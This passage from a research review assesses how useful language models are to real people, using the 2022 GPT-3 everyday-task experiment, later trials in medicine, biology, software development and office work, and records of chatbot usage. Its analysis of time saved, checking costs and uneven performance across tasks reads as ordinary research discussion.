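| $D$ | Devising a prompt pattern and a way to read the answers | Choosing "The sum of … and … is:" |
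| $W$ | Applying the pattern to one item | Filling in 13 and 2 |
| $U$ | Extracting the answer from the model's text | Finding 15 at the end of a long sentence |
| $V$ | Validating the answer | Noticing that "a number" is true but useless |
| $L$ | Loss of quality, from 0 (useful) to 1 (useless) | |
| $G$ | Producing an answer without the model | Adding 13 and 2 |

For $n$ items of the same task, the unassisted and assisted costs are

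$$C_H(n) = n\,\big(L_H + \beta G\big)$$

$$C_{H,M}(n) = \alpha D + n\,\big(L_M + \gamma (W + U) + \delta V\big)$$

Each term is an average over items and answers and, in the assisted case, also over the prompts people write. $L_H$ is the loss in people's own answers, and $L_M$ is the loss in the answers they get from the model. The Greek letters are weights that put seconds of effort and loss of quality on the same scale.

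A person devises the pattern once but repeats the other steps for every item, so using a model can waste time on one item and save time on many. Suppose that the quality is the same either way, devising the pattern takes 60 seconds, the other steps take 40 seconds per item, and doing an item unaided takes 50 seconds. The first item then takes 100 seconds with the model and 50 without. Six items take 300 seconds either way, and the model is faster for any larger number. Someone calculating discounts for 100 price labels would save almost 16 minutes by using the model.

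A small difference in quality can cancel this advantage. If a useless answer is as bad as 100 wasted seconds, and the model's average loss is 0.1 higher than the person's, the difference is as bad as wasting 10 seconds per item. The model also saves 10 seconds per item, so the user never recovers the initial 60 seconds.

The formula treats a bad answer as a loss of quality, but a user who notices the problem can also discard the answer and do the item by hand. In the same example, that item would take 90 seconds in total, instead of the 50 it would take by hand alone. The model would then save time in the long run only if more than 80% of its answers were usable. At 90%, it would save an average of 5 seconds per item and break even after 12 items instead of six.

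### Design of the experiment

Casares and colleagues recruited volunteers through social networks and internet forums and divided them at random into two groups. In the end, 36 people did the tasks with GPT-3 and 34 did them without. The researchers chose four tasks, with three items each, to represent four of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory that Hendrycks and colleagues later used to define AGI.

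| Task | Ability | What makes an item harder |
|---|---|---|
| Work out a discounted price | Numerical | More operations |
| Email a customer about the result of an investment | Communication | Worse news |
| Suggest a recipe | Reasoning | More ingredients and utensils |
| Write a song for a two-year-old about some animals | Creative writing | More animals |

The group with GPT-3 filled in two questionnaires. In the first, they read an explanation of "autocompletion" systems with some examples, then wrote a prompt for each of the 12 items. The researchers ran all 432 prompts through davinci-instruct, a version of GPT-3 with some training in following instructions. In the second questionnaire, each person read the model's responses to their own prompts, extracted the relevant part of each, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. The other group did the same 12 items unaided and rated their own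 answers.

The researchers converted the ratings to losses, so that a rating of 5 became 0, a rating of 3 became 0.5 and a rating of 1 became 1. A member of the team also rated GPT-3's answers. They measured effort in seconds and used medians, because some volunteers took breaks despite instructions not to. To separate the effort of devising a pattern from the effort of applying it, they assumed that the first prompt for each task included both, while the second and third included only the latter.

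### Time and quality

| Task | Effort with GPT-3 | Mean loss with GPT-3 | Mean loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Higher | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Customer emails | Higher | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Recipes | Higher | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Song lyrics | No clear difference | 0.47 | 0.47 |

For discounts and emails, people spent more effort with GPT-3 than without it and found the results less useful. The average rating for discounts was about 2.6 out of 5 with the model and 3.8 without it. For recipes, the ratings were equal, but using the model took more effort. GPT-3 roughly matched unaided work on both measures only for song lyrics. Casares and colleagues suggest that language models do best here because a song is easy to request and judge but hard to write.

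The evidence for the extra effort is very strong for discounts and recipes, with p-values below one in a million, but weaker for emails, where the p-value is about 0.01. A study of 70 people could easily miss a small difference, so the two equal ratings are limited evidence of equality.

The recipe result also compares different kinds of output. People working alone just named a dish, whereas GPT-3 often wrote a whole recipe that included ingredients not on the list. Naming a dish takes much less time than reading a recipe, so part of the extra effort came from the model's longer answers. Some users would have preferred the longer answer if it had used only the ingredients they had.

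In the email task, a third of the prompts did not give the model enough information, compared with at most 14% in the other tasks. Devising a prompt also took by far the longest for emails. Someone who knows what happened to the investment can write the email themselves, but to use the model they first have to explain the situation. The time and the omissions made GPT-3 less useful as a tool, but they don't show that it was bad at writing emails.

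People with good English and some experience of language models tended to do better, while experience with digital assistants made no apparent difference. Casares and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between experience with language models and self-rated loss, but no correlation between that experience and the researcher's ratings. They suggest that inexperienced people may be easier to impress. However, PabloAMC's *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2021), which documents their data, uses a scale from 1 (never heard of language models) to 5 (intensive user). If the analysis used that scale, a negative correlation would mean that experienced users were easier to impress.

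### Intent, understanding and competence

Casares and colleagues also wanted to know why GPT-3 failed. They started from an idea in AI safety, where a system is aligned if it does what people want. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe one way to divide this problem, which they credit to the researcher Paul Christiano. The system has to intend to do what the person wants, and it has to be competent enough to succeed. Casares and colleagues add a third requirement:

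$$\text{alignment} = \text{intent} + \text{understanding} + \text{competence}$$

The plus signs only mean that all three are necessary. Understanding here means command understanding, or whether the system identifies the task it is asked to do, which does not require a full grasp of the language. A dog that fetches its owner's slippers on request has understood the command in this sense.

The paper illustrates this with two prompts for a children's song. One began "A song for a two-year-old child about a bird in a cage" and ended with "goes like this". GPT-3 continued with a verse about a caged bird, though the lines in the paper omit a mouse that the prompt also mentioned. The other prompt told the model that it needed to write a song about a skateboarding cat and a dog with a ball. GPT-3 replied, "This is your chance to be creative!" It could evidently produce a verse, but it continued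 the second prompt as if it were the start of a writing exercise for someone else.

A capable system that does the wrong task can be more dangerous than one that does nothing useful. In another example, a user asks for the ingredients of a "brownie bomb" and the model explains how to make a real bomb.

The 2022 experiment leaves out intent on the grounds that language models are not agents and can be assumed to "want" to do the task. Kenton and colleagues, more cautiously, consider it unclear whether existing systems have intentions, and point out that nobody knows how to define an AI system's intent mathematically. The experiment's assumption was reasonable for a program that only continued text, but is harder to justify for models that pursue goals over many steps.

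### What failure on easy items shows

To separate understanding from capability, Casares and colleagues look at how loss changes with difficulty, as in the measure of generality described earlier. If a model does well on the easiest items and worse on harder ones, it must have understood the command, so its failures on the harder ones are due to limited capability. If it does badly even on the easiest items, they suspect it did not understand the command.

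Casares and colleagues used the researcher's ratings for this analysis because volunteers had judged usefulness instead of correctness, and someone who can work out a two-for-one offer in their head may not find the right answer very useful. By these ratings, GPT-3's loss on discounts increased with difficulty, but was already 0.71 on the easiest item. The team interprets this as an understanding gap.

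The other tasks showed no clear trend, so the claim that GPT-3 had trouble understanding commands rests mostly on one task. The difficulty scales may partly explain the lack of a trend. Casares and colleagues expected people to take more care over emails with worse news because people dislike delivering it, but there is no obvious reason why bad news should be harder for a language model to write.

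The inference is uncertain even for that task, because a model that understood the task but could not do arithmetic would also fail the easiest discount question. When they introduce the method, Casares and colleagues acknowledge that high loss on very easy items may mean no capability, no understanding or both. Incomplete prompts probably explain only a small part of the loss. If 14% of the prompts for the easiest item were incomplete and all of them produced useless answers, the average loss on the rest would still be about 0.66.

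An experiment published later in 2022 helps to test the inference. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues gave arithmetic word problems to several models, including text-davinci-001, another instruction-trained version of GPT-3. They tried four ways of asking.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 8.0% |
| The problem after eight solved examples | 14.0% |
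| The problem after eight examples with written reasoning | 36.8% |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 47.8% |

A tester who used only the first kind of prompt would have concluded that the model could hardly do these problems, but adding one sentence to the prompt raised its accuracy sixfold. Failure with a plain prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

But the same results also count against misunderstanding as the explanation. If the model had misidentified the kind of answer required, eight solved examples should have corrected that, but they helped only a little. Asking for intermediate steps helped much more. The model seems to have identified the task but needed a prompt that made it write out its working to get the right answer.

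This may not explain the failures on the easiest discounts, though, because those may take only one step, while the problems in the table take several. On two sets of mostly one-step problems, the extra sentence made little difference to a later model, text-davinci-002. Its accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other.

The wrong answers would be more informative than the average loss. GPT-3 had probably understood the request if it gave a wrong price, but probably not if it replied with a remark about shopping. *Your Prompt is My Command*, a later paper by Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), suggests asking the same question in several ways. A model that succeeds with only some wordings has the capability but is sensitive to language. If it fails with every wording tried, it probably lacks the capability, though an untried wording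 might still work.

The evidence for the general distinction between understanding and competence is stronger than the evidence for the understanding gap in the discount task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that making a language model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), people preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations and ratings, to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, so OpenAI describes it as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had. People's preferences probably reflect style and accuracy as well as command understanding, but they would be unlikely to prefer a much smaller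 model if capability were all that mattered.

### How far the results can be trusted

The experiment's comparison of effort appears to add all the work of devising a prompt to the work of handling a single item, which is the worst case for GPT-3. By this method, the model in the invented example above would take twice as long, even though it saves time from the seventh item on. The published comparison is a good guide to one-off requests but not to repetitive work.

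The estimate of the time people need to devise a prompt may also be too high. A person's first attempt at a task takes longer partly because the task is unfamiliar, with or without a model. Casares and colleagues assume that people working without a model do not get faster with practice, and they count any extra time on the first prompt as time spent devising it.

The volunteers also wrote all their prompts before they saw any of the model's responses, so they couldn't add a missing detail or rephrase a request the model had misinterpreted. Most people who use a language model learn from its mistakes. Schellaert and colleagues treat this learning, and the effort it takes, as part of the prompting process.

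Other features of the experiment favoured GPT-3. Validation time was measured as the time people took to choose a rating from 1 to 5. Making sure that a discounted price is right could take as long as calculating it, so real checking would probably take longer. The model's answers also had no consequences. A real customer who received a confusing email about a loss might have called to complain, and the formula would have to include the time spent on that call. Casares and colleagues note that the stakes of this task were hard to simulate.

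The usefulness ratings are also hard to compare, because one group rated the model's answers and the other rated its own. Casares and colleagues point out that people often overrate themselves, so the difference of 0.30 for discounts may be partly due to this bias. A better design would have independent judges rate both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. Having one researcher rate GPT-3's answers gave the volunteers' prompts a common standard, but one person's judgement is weak evidence for the claim about understanding.

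Four tasks are too few to represent everyday life. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random from all everyday tasks, three failures out of four would be consistent with failure on anything from about a fifth of those tasks to almost all of them. The volunteers were not a random sample either. People who answer an internet forum post about a research study may be better than average at writing prompts, or more patient. All the volunteers worked in English, and Casares and colleagues expected the results in other languages to differ significantly.

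The experiment shows that GPT-3 was not a useful assistant for these volunteers on most of these tasks, at least for one-off requests. The broader claim that it was far from general-purpose is plausible, but four tasks are too few to establish it. The explanation based on how well GPT-3 understood commands is the least certain.

### GPT-3's results and the lasting method

The finding that people would do better without the model applies to an early version of GPT-3. The instructions described it as a system for completing text. It was not a chat assistant and could not ask for a missing detail. Casares and colleagues expected the result to change as models improved and users adapted to them. OpenAI made its updated instruction-following models the default for developers in January 2022, five months before the paper appeared in the conference proceedings.

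Tricks of wording also matter less than they used to. According to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, asking for step-by-step thinking helps GPT-4 less than it helped earlier models. Wording still matters, since even GPT-5 loses some accuracy when testers require it to succeed on several versions of the same instruction. But it is no longer safe to assume that a leading model has a gap as large as the one Kojima and colleagues found.

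The method has held up better than the result. It tests prompts from the people who need the work done, counts their time as well as the quality of the answers, and compares both with what they could do alone. None of this depends on GPT-3. Schellaert and colleagues developed it into a measure they call human-centred generality, which gives a separate value for each user $h$ of a model $M$:

$$V_h(M) = \sum_{t,p} P(t \mid h)\,P(p \mid t, h, M)\,v_h(M, t, p)$$

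The first factor is how likely the user is to need task $t$, the second is how likely they are to write prompt $p$ for it, and the third is how useful the model would then be to them, minus their effort. Suppose a model is fully useful with a good prompt and useless with a bad one. If an expert writes a good prompt 90% of the time and a beginner does so 30% of the time, the model has a value of 0.9 for the expert and 0.3 for the beginner. Training the model to respond well to ordinary requests could raise the beginner's value to 0.9 without giving the model any new abilities.

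This value is an average, so it can be high even if the model does poorly on some tasks. To show that a model is general-purpose for someone, a tester would also need to report the results for each task, as Casares and colleagues did.

Casares and colleagues published their volunteers' prompts for others to try on newer models. They encrypted the file to keep the prompts out of training data, although the key is in the public documentation. In their view, testing a new model then only requires evaluating its answers. But the volunteers wrote these prompts for an autocompletion system, and might prompt a chat assistant differently. The time it takes to extract and check an answer also depends on what the model writes. To find out whether a newer model saves people effort, researchers need to time people using it, as later trials have done.

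## Trials of people working with and without a model

In the 2022 experiment, volunteers took longer with GPT-3 than without it on most of the four everyday tasks. Several research teams have since run trials with newer models. None of the trials below repeats those four tasks, but together they show where models now help people and where they still do not.

### Generality for a particular user

Schellaert and colleagues proposed a measure called human-centred generality, under which a model can be general for one user but not for another, depending on their tasks and prompts.

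The measure also captures several problems that benchmarks leave out. A wrong or unsafe answer can have consequences well beyond the task. Answers are harder to check when a model sounds equally confident about all of them. People whose tasks are all different also have fewer chances to reuse a prompt that worked.

Models are harder to compare when each has a separate value for each user. Suppose model A has a value of 0.8 for experts and 0.3 for beginners, while model B has values of 0.6 and 0.5. Model A is better on average if most users are experts, and model B if most are beginners. Schellaert and colleagues accept that testers will often need to average over many people, but want them to state which mix of people they assumed. The values also change over time, as users learn what a model can do and developers adapt it to its users.

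A trial measures a small part of how general a model is. Researchers usually choose the tasks, let participants write their own prompts, and compare their results with those of people working without the model. If the model makes no difference, the likely explanations are that it can't do the task, that people can't convey the task or use the answer, or that checking the answer takes as much time as the model saves.

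Which explanation is right matters because each calls for a different remedy. A more capable model can do more tasks, but it won't help much if users leave out information and its replies don't prompt them to add it. If the problem is the time spent checking output, even a much better model may save little time until people can rely on it without reviewing everything. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by testing the model alone on the same tasks and recording how participants spend their time.

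### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people alone, models alone, and people using models on the same 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the main study, 650 paid participants received a small bonus for each correct answer. In the part with AI, they had to send the model at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked.

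On mathematics, people did better with GPT-4o than on their own, but worse than GPT-4o did without them. A lack of capability can't explain this shortfall, since the model could answer the questions when it received the full text. Chang and colleagues found that participants' messages were more ambiguous than the original questions. But people sometimes noticed mistakes in a model's reasoning, which helped more with Llama because Llama made more mistakes.

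These two effects narrowed the gap in accuracy between the models. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was more accurate than Llama by an average of 25 percentage points. The gap shrank to 9 points when people asked the model straight away, and to 5 points when they first tried the question themselves. A benchmark can therefore exaggerate how much a user would gain by switching to a stronger model.

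Benchmark results also poorly predicted how well people using a model did on individual questions. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If users had obtained the model's usual answers, the correlation would have been at least 0.88. Participants were given questions written out in full on the screen. People with a problem of their own have to put it into words first, which could make the shortfall larger.

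### Health advice

In health care, users often don't know which details matter. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Tan, Thompson and colleagues, all from Google, tested whether a chatbot can make up for this. They randomly assigned users of Google's health app to different versions of a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. All the versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions.

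The control version had brief instructions to answer health questions without diagnosing or recommending treatment. The guided versions also asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect at the appointment and suggested questions for the clinician. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 adults.

| Share of conversations with a positive rating | Control | Guided |
|---|---|---|
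| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Clinician rated the preparation as comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinician rated it as suited to the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% |

Every group used the same model, so the control group missed help that the model could have given. GPT-3 couldn't ask the 2022 volunteers for missing details, but a chatbot can, and the trial suggests that it is worth instructing one to do so.

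The trial doesn't show that either version is better than preparing without AI, because every participant had a chatbot. Patients rated only about half of the conversations, including just 79 in the control group. Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings, which is a reason for caution about any trial that relies on users to judge the help they received, as the 2022 experiment largely did.

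A model that asks better questions can still give bad advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on when to seek care, cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. The evaluation used prepared case descriptions, so a patient's failure to mention a symptom can't explain the errors.

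Expert users don't always catch such errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of a medical decision-support tool, 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions. The researchers did not warn them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians were more accurate with the model but also relied on it when they should not have. Average accuracy alone would not have shown the new errors.

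### Laboratory work

Laboratory work also requires physical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

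Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes, this is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The data are consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Models most likely helped modestly, but they may not have helped at all.

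The models had done well on written biology tests, but in the trial they often made mistakes on the more specialised questions. Participants also struggled to get accurate answers that fitted the task. The trial can't show how much of the problem came from the models and how much from the way people used them. Complete inexperience with chatbots probably doesn't explain it, since everyone had four hours of training with language models before the trial.

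During the trial, people who had models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Software development

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with professionals in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

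The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Specialists in economics had predicted a gain of 39%, and specialists in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers were free to ignore the AI tools. If they had used them only when doing so saved time, having access to them could not have slowed anyone down. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace. But their estimates suggest that most did not realise they were slower.

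Checking the AI's output contributed to the slowdown but cannot account for all of it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting.

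Developers also had difficulty conveying the task to the models, because the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers knew many things about them that nobody had written down. In early evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help but left out tests or documentation that the projects required.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting. They cite trials by Peng and colleagues and by Paradis and colleagues that found speedups of 56% and 21%, though on tasks created for the experiments. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a basic web server, which requires no knowledge of an existing project and resembles many examples in a model's training data.

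METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 others, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

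The new results suggest a speedup, though both intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

A trial can underestimate the benefit of AI if developers leave out the tasks it helps with. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. It also had trouble measuring time, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited.

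The developers' reluctance is some evidence that the tools were useful, but the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about this. The same caution applies to a survey by METR (2026), in which people typically reported that AI tools tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

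### Office work and the cost of checking

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of work than any of these trials. The OpenAI team asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn real work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation, each with a written request and any files needed. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as or better than the expert's on 47.6% of tasks.

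GDPval is not a trial of people using models, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time an expert could save. The expert asks a model to do the task, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time to do the task by hand and $w$ the chance that the model's work is good enough, the expected time is

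$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

On average, doing a task by hand took 404 minutes and reviewing the model's work took 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues set $w$ to the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which reviewers preferred its work to the expert's. They also considered an expert who keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. In the table, a speedup below 1 means using the model takes longer.

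| Model | Win rate | Speedup ignoring review | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finished tasks in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as an expert. The estimated speedup from trying the model once falls to 1.12 times when the time spent reviewing its work and redoing its failures is included. Averaged over all tasks, its successes save 158 minutes per task, but running the model and checking its work take about 113 minutes. By this estimate, a model's work has to be good enough more than 28% of the time to save any time.

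The formula also shows how review time can limit the gain from a better model. If GPT-5's work were good enough every time but still took 109 minutes to review, experts would be only about 3.6 times as fast. To gain more than that, they would have to review the work for less time. Reviewing less is safer when a model's failures are predictable, which is one practical reason to measure generality separately from capability.

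Several of the assumptions underestimate how much time the models save. The calculation counts a model's work as a failure unless it is better than the expert's, but reviewers who re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses considered only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only 29% of the work that wasn't better than theirs, the speedup would be about 2.2. The review times come from people comparing several pieces of work, and someone checking a single answer to their own request might be quicker.

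Other assumptions favour the models. The estimate for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model that can't do a task may fail it every time. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that a reviewer misses. In about 3% of GPT-5's losses, its work would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.

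The requests were also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, by leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. The formula does not include the time an expert spends writing a full request. GDPval also leaves out physical work, communication between people and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, so it covers many occupations but only part of each.

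### Why users can't tell which tasks will fail

In a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that seemed similar. They called this pattern a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain how this can happen and why users get so little warning from average scores.

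Imagine all possible tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. An AI system knows the right answer at certain points on the line and fills the gaps by interpolating between the nearest known answers. If a task is at distance $d$ from one end of a gap of length $X$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d\,(X-d)}{X}$$

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. It reaches at most 0.5 in a gap of length 2, but can reach 2 in a gap of length 8. A user can see that two tasks are similar but not where the known points are, so success on one task doesn't reliably predict success on a similar one.

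Gans compares the system to a bridge with spans of 2 metres and 8 metres between its supports. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the longer spans. Weighted by distance, the average span is 6.8 metres. In the same way, users meet the large gaps in a system's knowledge more often than a simple average over gaps would suggest.

Suppose a user can accept an average span of up to 6 metres. An inspector who reports an average of 5 metres would approve the bridge, but the user should stay off it. A user who could see the supports could still cross the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans calls a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones "blind" and one who can "calibrated".

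He scores a perfect answer as 1 and not using the system as 0, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared error. He assumes that the known points are scattered at random. If the penalties are just large enough to cancel the gains of someone who trusts the system blindly, his formula gives a perfectly calibrated user a value of about a third from the same answers.

Adding supports halfway along every span would reduce the lengths to 1 metre and 4 metres. The bridge would be safer everywhere, but the longer spans would still make up 80% of its length. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures can persist as models improve. His explanation assumes that progress shrinks all the gaps in proportion. Developers could make the system less jagged by finding the largest gaps and filling those first, which Gans treats as a separate way to improve it.

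Real users also have some sense of where models will fail, since Zhou and colleagues found that models do worse on questions that people expect to be hard. But people who can judge a task's difficulty can still misjudge whether AI will help with it. In Becker and colleagues' trial, the developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, yet the developers were wrong about whether AI would save time.

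### What a few domains show about generality

The finding about GPT-3 no longer describes what people can expect from a language model. GPT-4o helped people with mathematics, and the physicians were more accurate with a model's help. Gans also cites a trial by Noy and Zhang, in which ChatGPT made people faster and better at professional writing, and one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which an AI assistant made customer-support agents more productive. But the benefits vary widely between tasks and users, and the laboratory trial found no clear benefit.

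These results are too few to show that a model is general-purpose. Even if a model had helped people in all of five randomly chosen domains, it could still, at the 95% confidence level, provide no benefit in up to 45% of domains. Researchers also don't choose domains at random. They tend to study work that people already do with models, or work where the results matter for safety.

The trials also make different comparisons, so a benefit in one doesn't imply a benefit in another. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet, METR compared work with and without AI tools, and Tan and colleagues compared two ways of instructing the same model. Trials also lag behind the technology because they can take months to run and longer to publish. Tan and colleagues' trial ended in May 2026 but used a model released in 2025.

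Researchers could test human-centred generality directly by following the same people through all their tasks. They could ask participants to list everything they need to do in a week, randomly choose the tasks for which a model is allowed, and record the time, quality and later corrections for each. METR did much of this for one profession. A similar trial of everyday tasks would show how many of a person's tasks the model helps with, but METR's second trial suggests that participants may no longer agree to do half of their tasks without a model.

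## What records of real use show

A trial tests a model on a few tasks, usually chosen by researchers. Records of real conversations cover whatever people bring to a model, so they are better evidence of how many purposes models serve. They are weaker evidence of how well models perform, because the requests have no agreed correct answers and people choose what to ask.

### How researchers collect and classify conversations

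The first large collections were public. LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from free websites where people could try and compare the models. WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations between a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models and users who agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Anyone can read these conversations and check how a researcher has classified them. But people who know that strangers may read their messages probably ask different things than people with private accounts do, and the models are long out of date.

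Companies that run chatbots have far larger records but keep the conversations private. They have a language model sort the messages into categories, and their researchers see only the totals. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5-mini put each message in one of 24 categories after reading it with up to ten earlier messages, since a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself. The sample leaves out business accounts, users who gave their age as under 18 and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

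*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, classifies about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, by the work they involve. The conversations took place from January to September 2024. The study uses O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database that breaks occupations down into tasks and 332 broader work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries. For each conversation, GPT-4o identified the activities that matched the user's goal and, separately, those that matched what the AI did. When someone wants to repair a bicycle, for example, the user's goal is repair and the AI's activity is explaining.

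Three newer sources cover 2026. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same method to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorted 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April. The third is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series that began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of over four million conversations with Claude. Its latest edition, a June report (Anthropic, 2026), sorts conversations by what they produce, such as an explanation or a document.

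The categories are often unclear even to people. Tomlinson's team had people label 195 conversations and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Small differences between categories are therefore not very reliable.

The results also depend on what the researchers count. Anthropic reports that a typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of messages in chat and Cowork (its tool for longer office tasks), while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, its programming tool, contains a single human prompt. A count of prompts would therefore give a blog post written in chat or Cowork 13 times the weight of one written in Claude Code.

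### What people use models for

The table shows how use of the consumer versions of ChatGPT changed over a year. The last row is what remains after the other five.

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, such as programming and calculation | 12% | 5% |
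| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| Self-expression, other and unclear | 7% | 11% |

People can use ChatGPT more for a task even as that task's share of messages falls. The total number of messages grew more than fivefold over the same period, so the number of writing messages more than tripled. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help lost share partly because programmers moved to other tools that use the same models. Such a move would appear as a decline in ChatGPT's records.

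Different products have very different patterns of use, even though their models have similar abilities.

| Product | Period | Share of use that is for work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer versions | June 2025 | 27% |
| Gemini, conversational use | April 2026 | 14% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | 45% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | February 2026 | 82–89% |

The figure for Claude comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues put it at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude in the study by Handa and colleagues, and attribute the difference partly to who uses each product and partly to the narrower set of conversations in the Claude study. Usage depends on the product and its customers as well as the model, so this gap doesn't measure how well the models program, and no single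 company's record shows everything its models can do.

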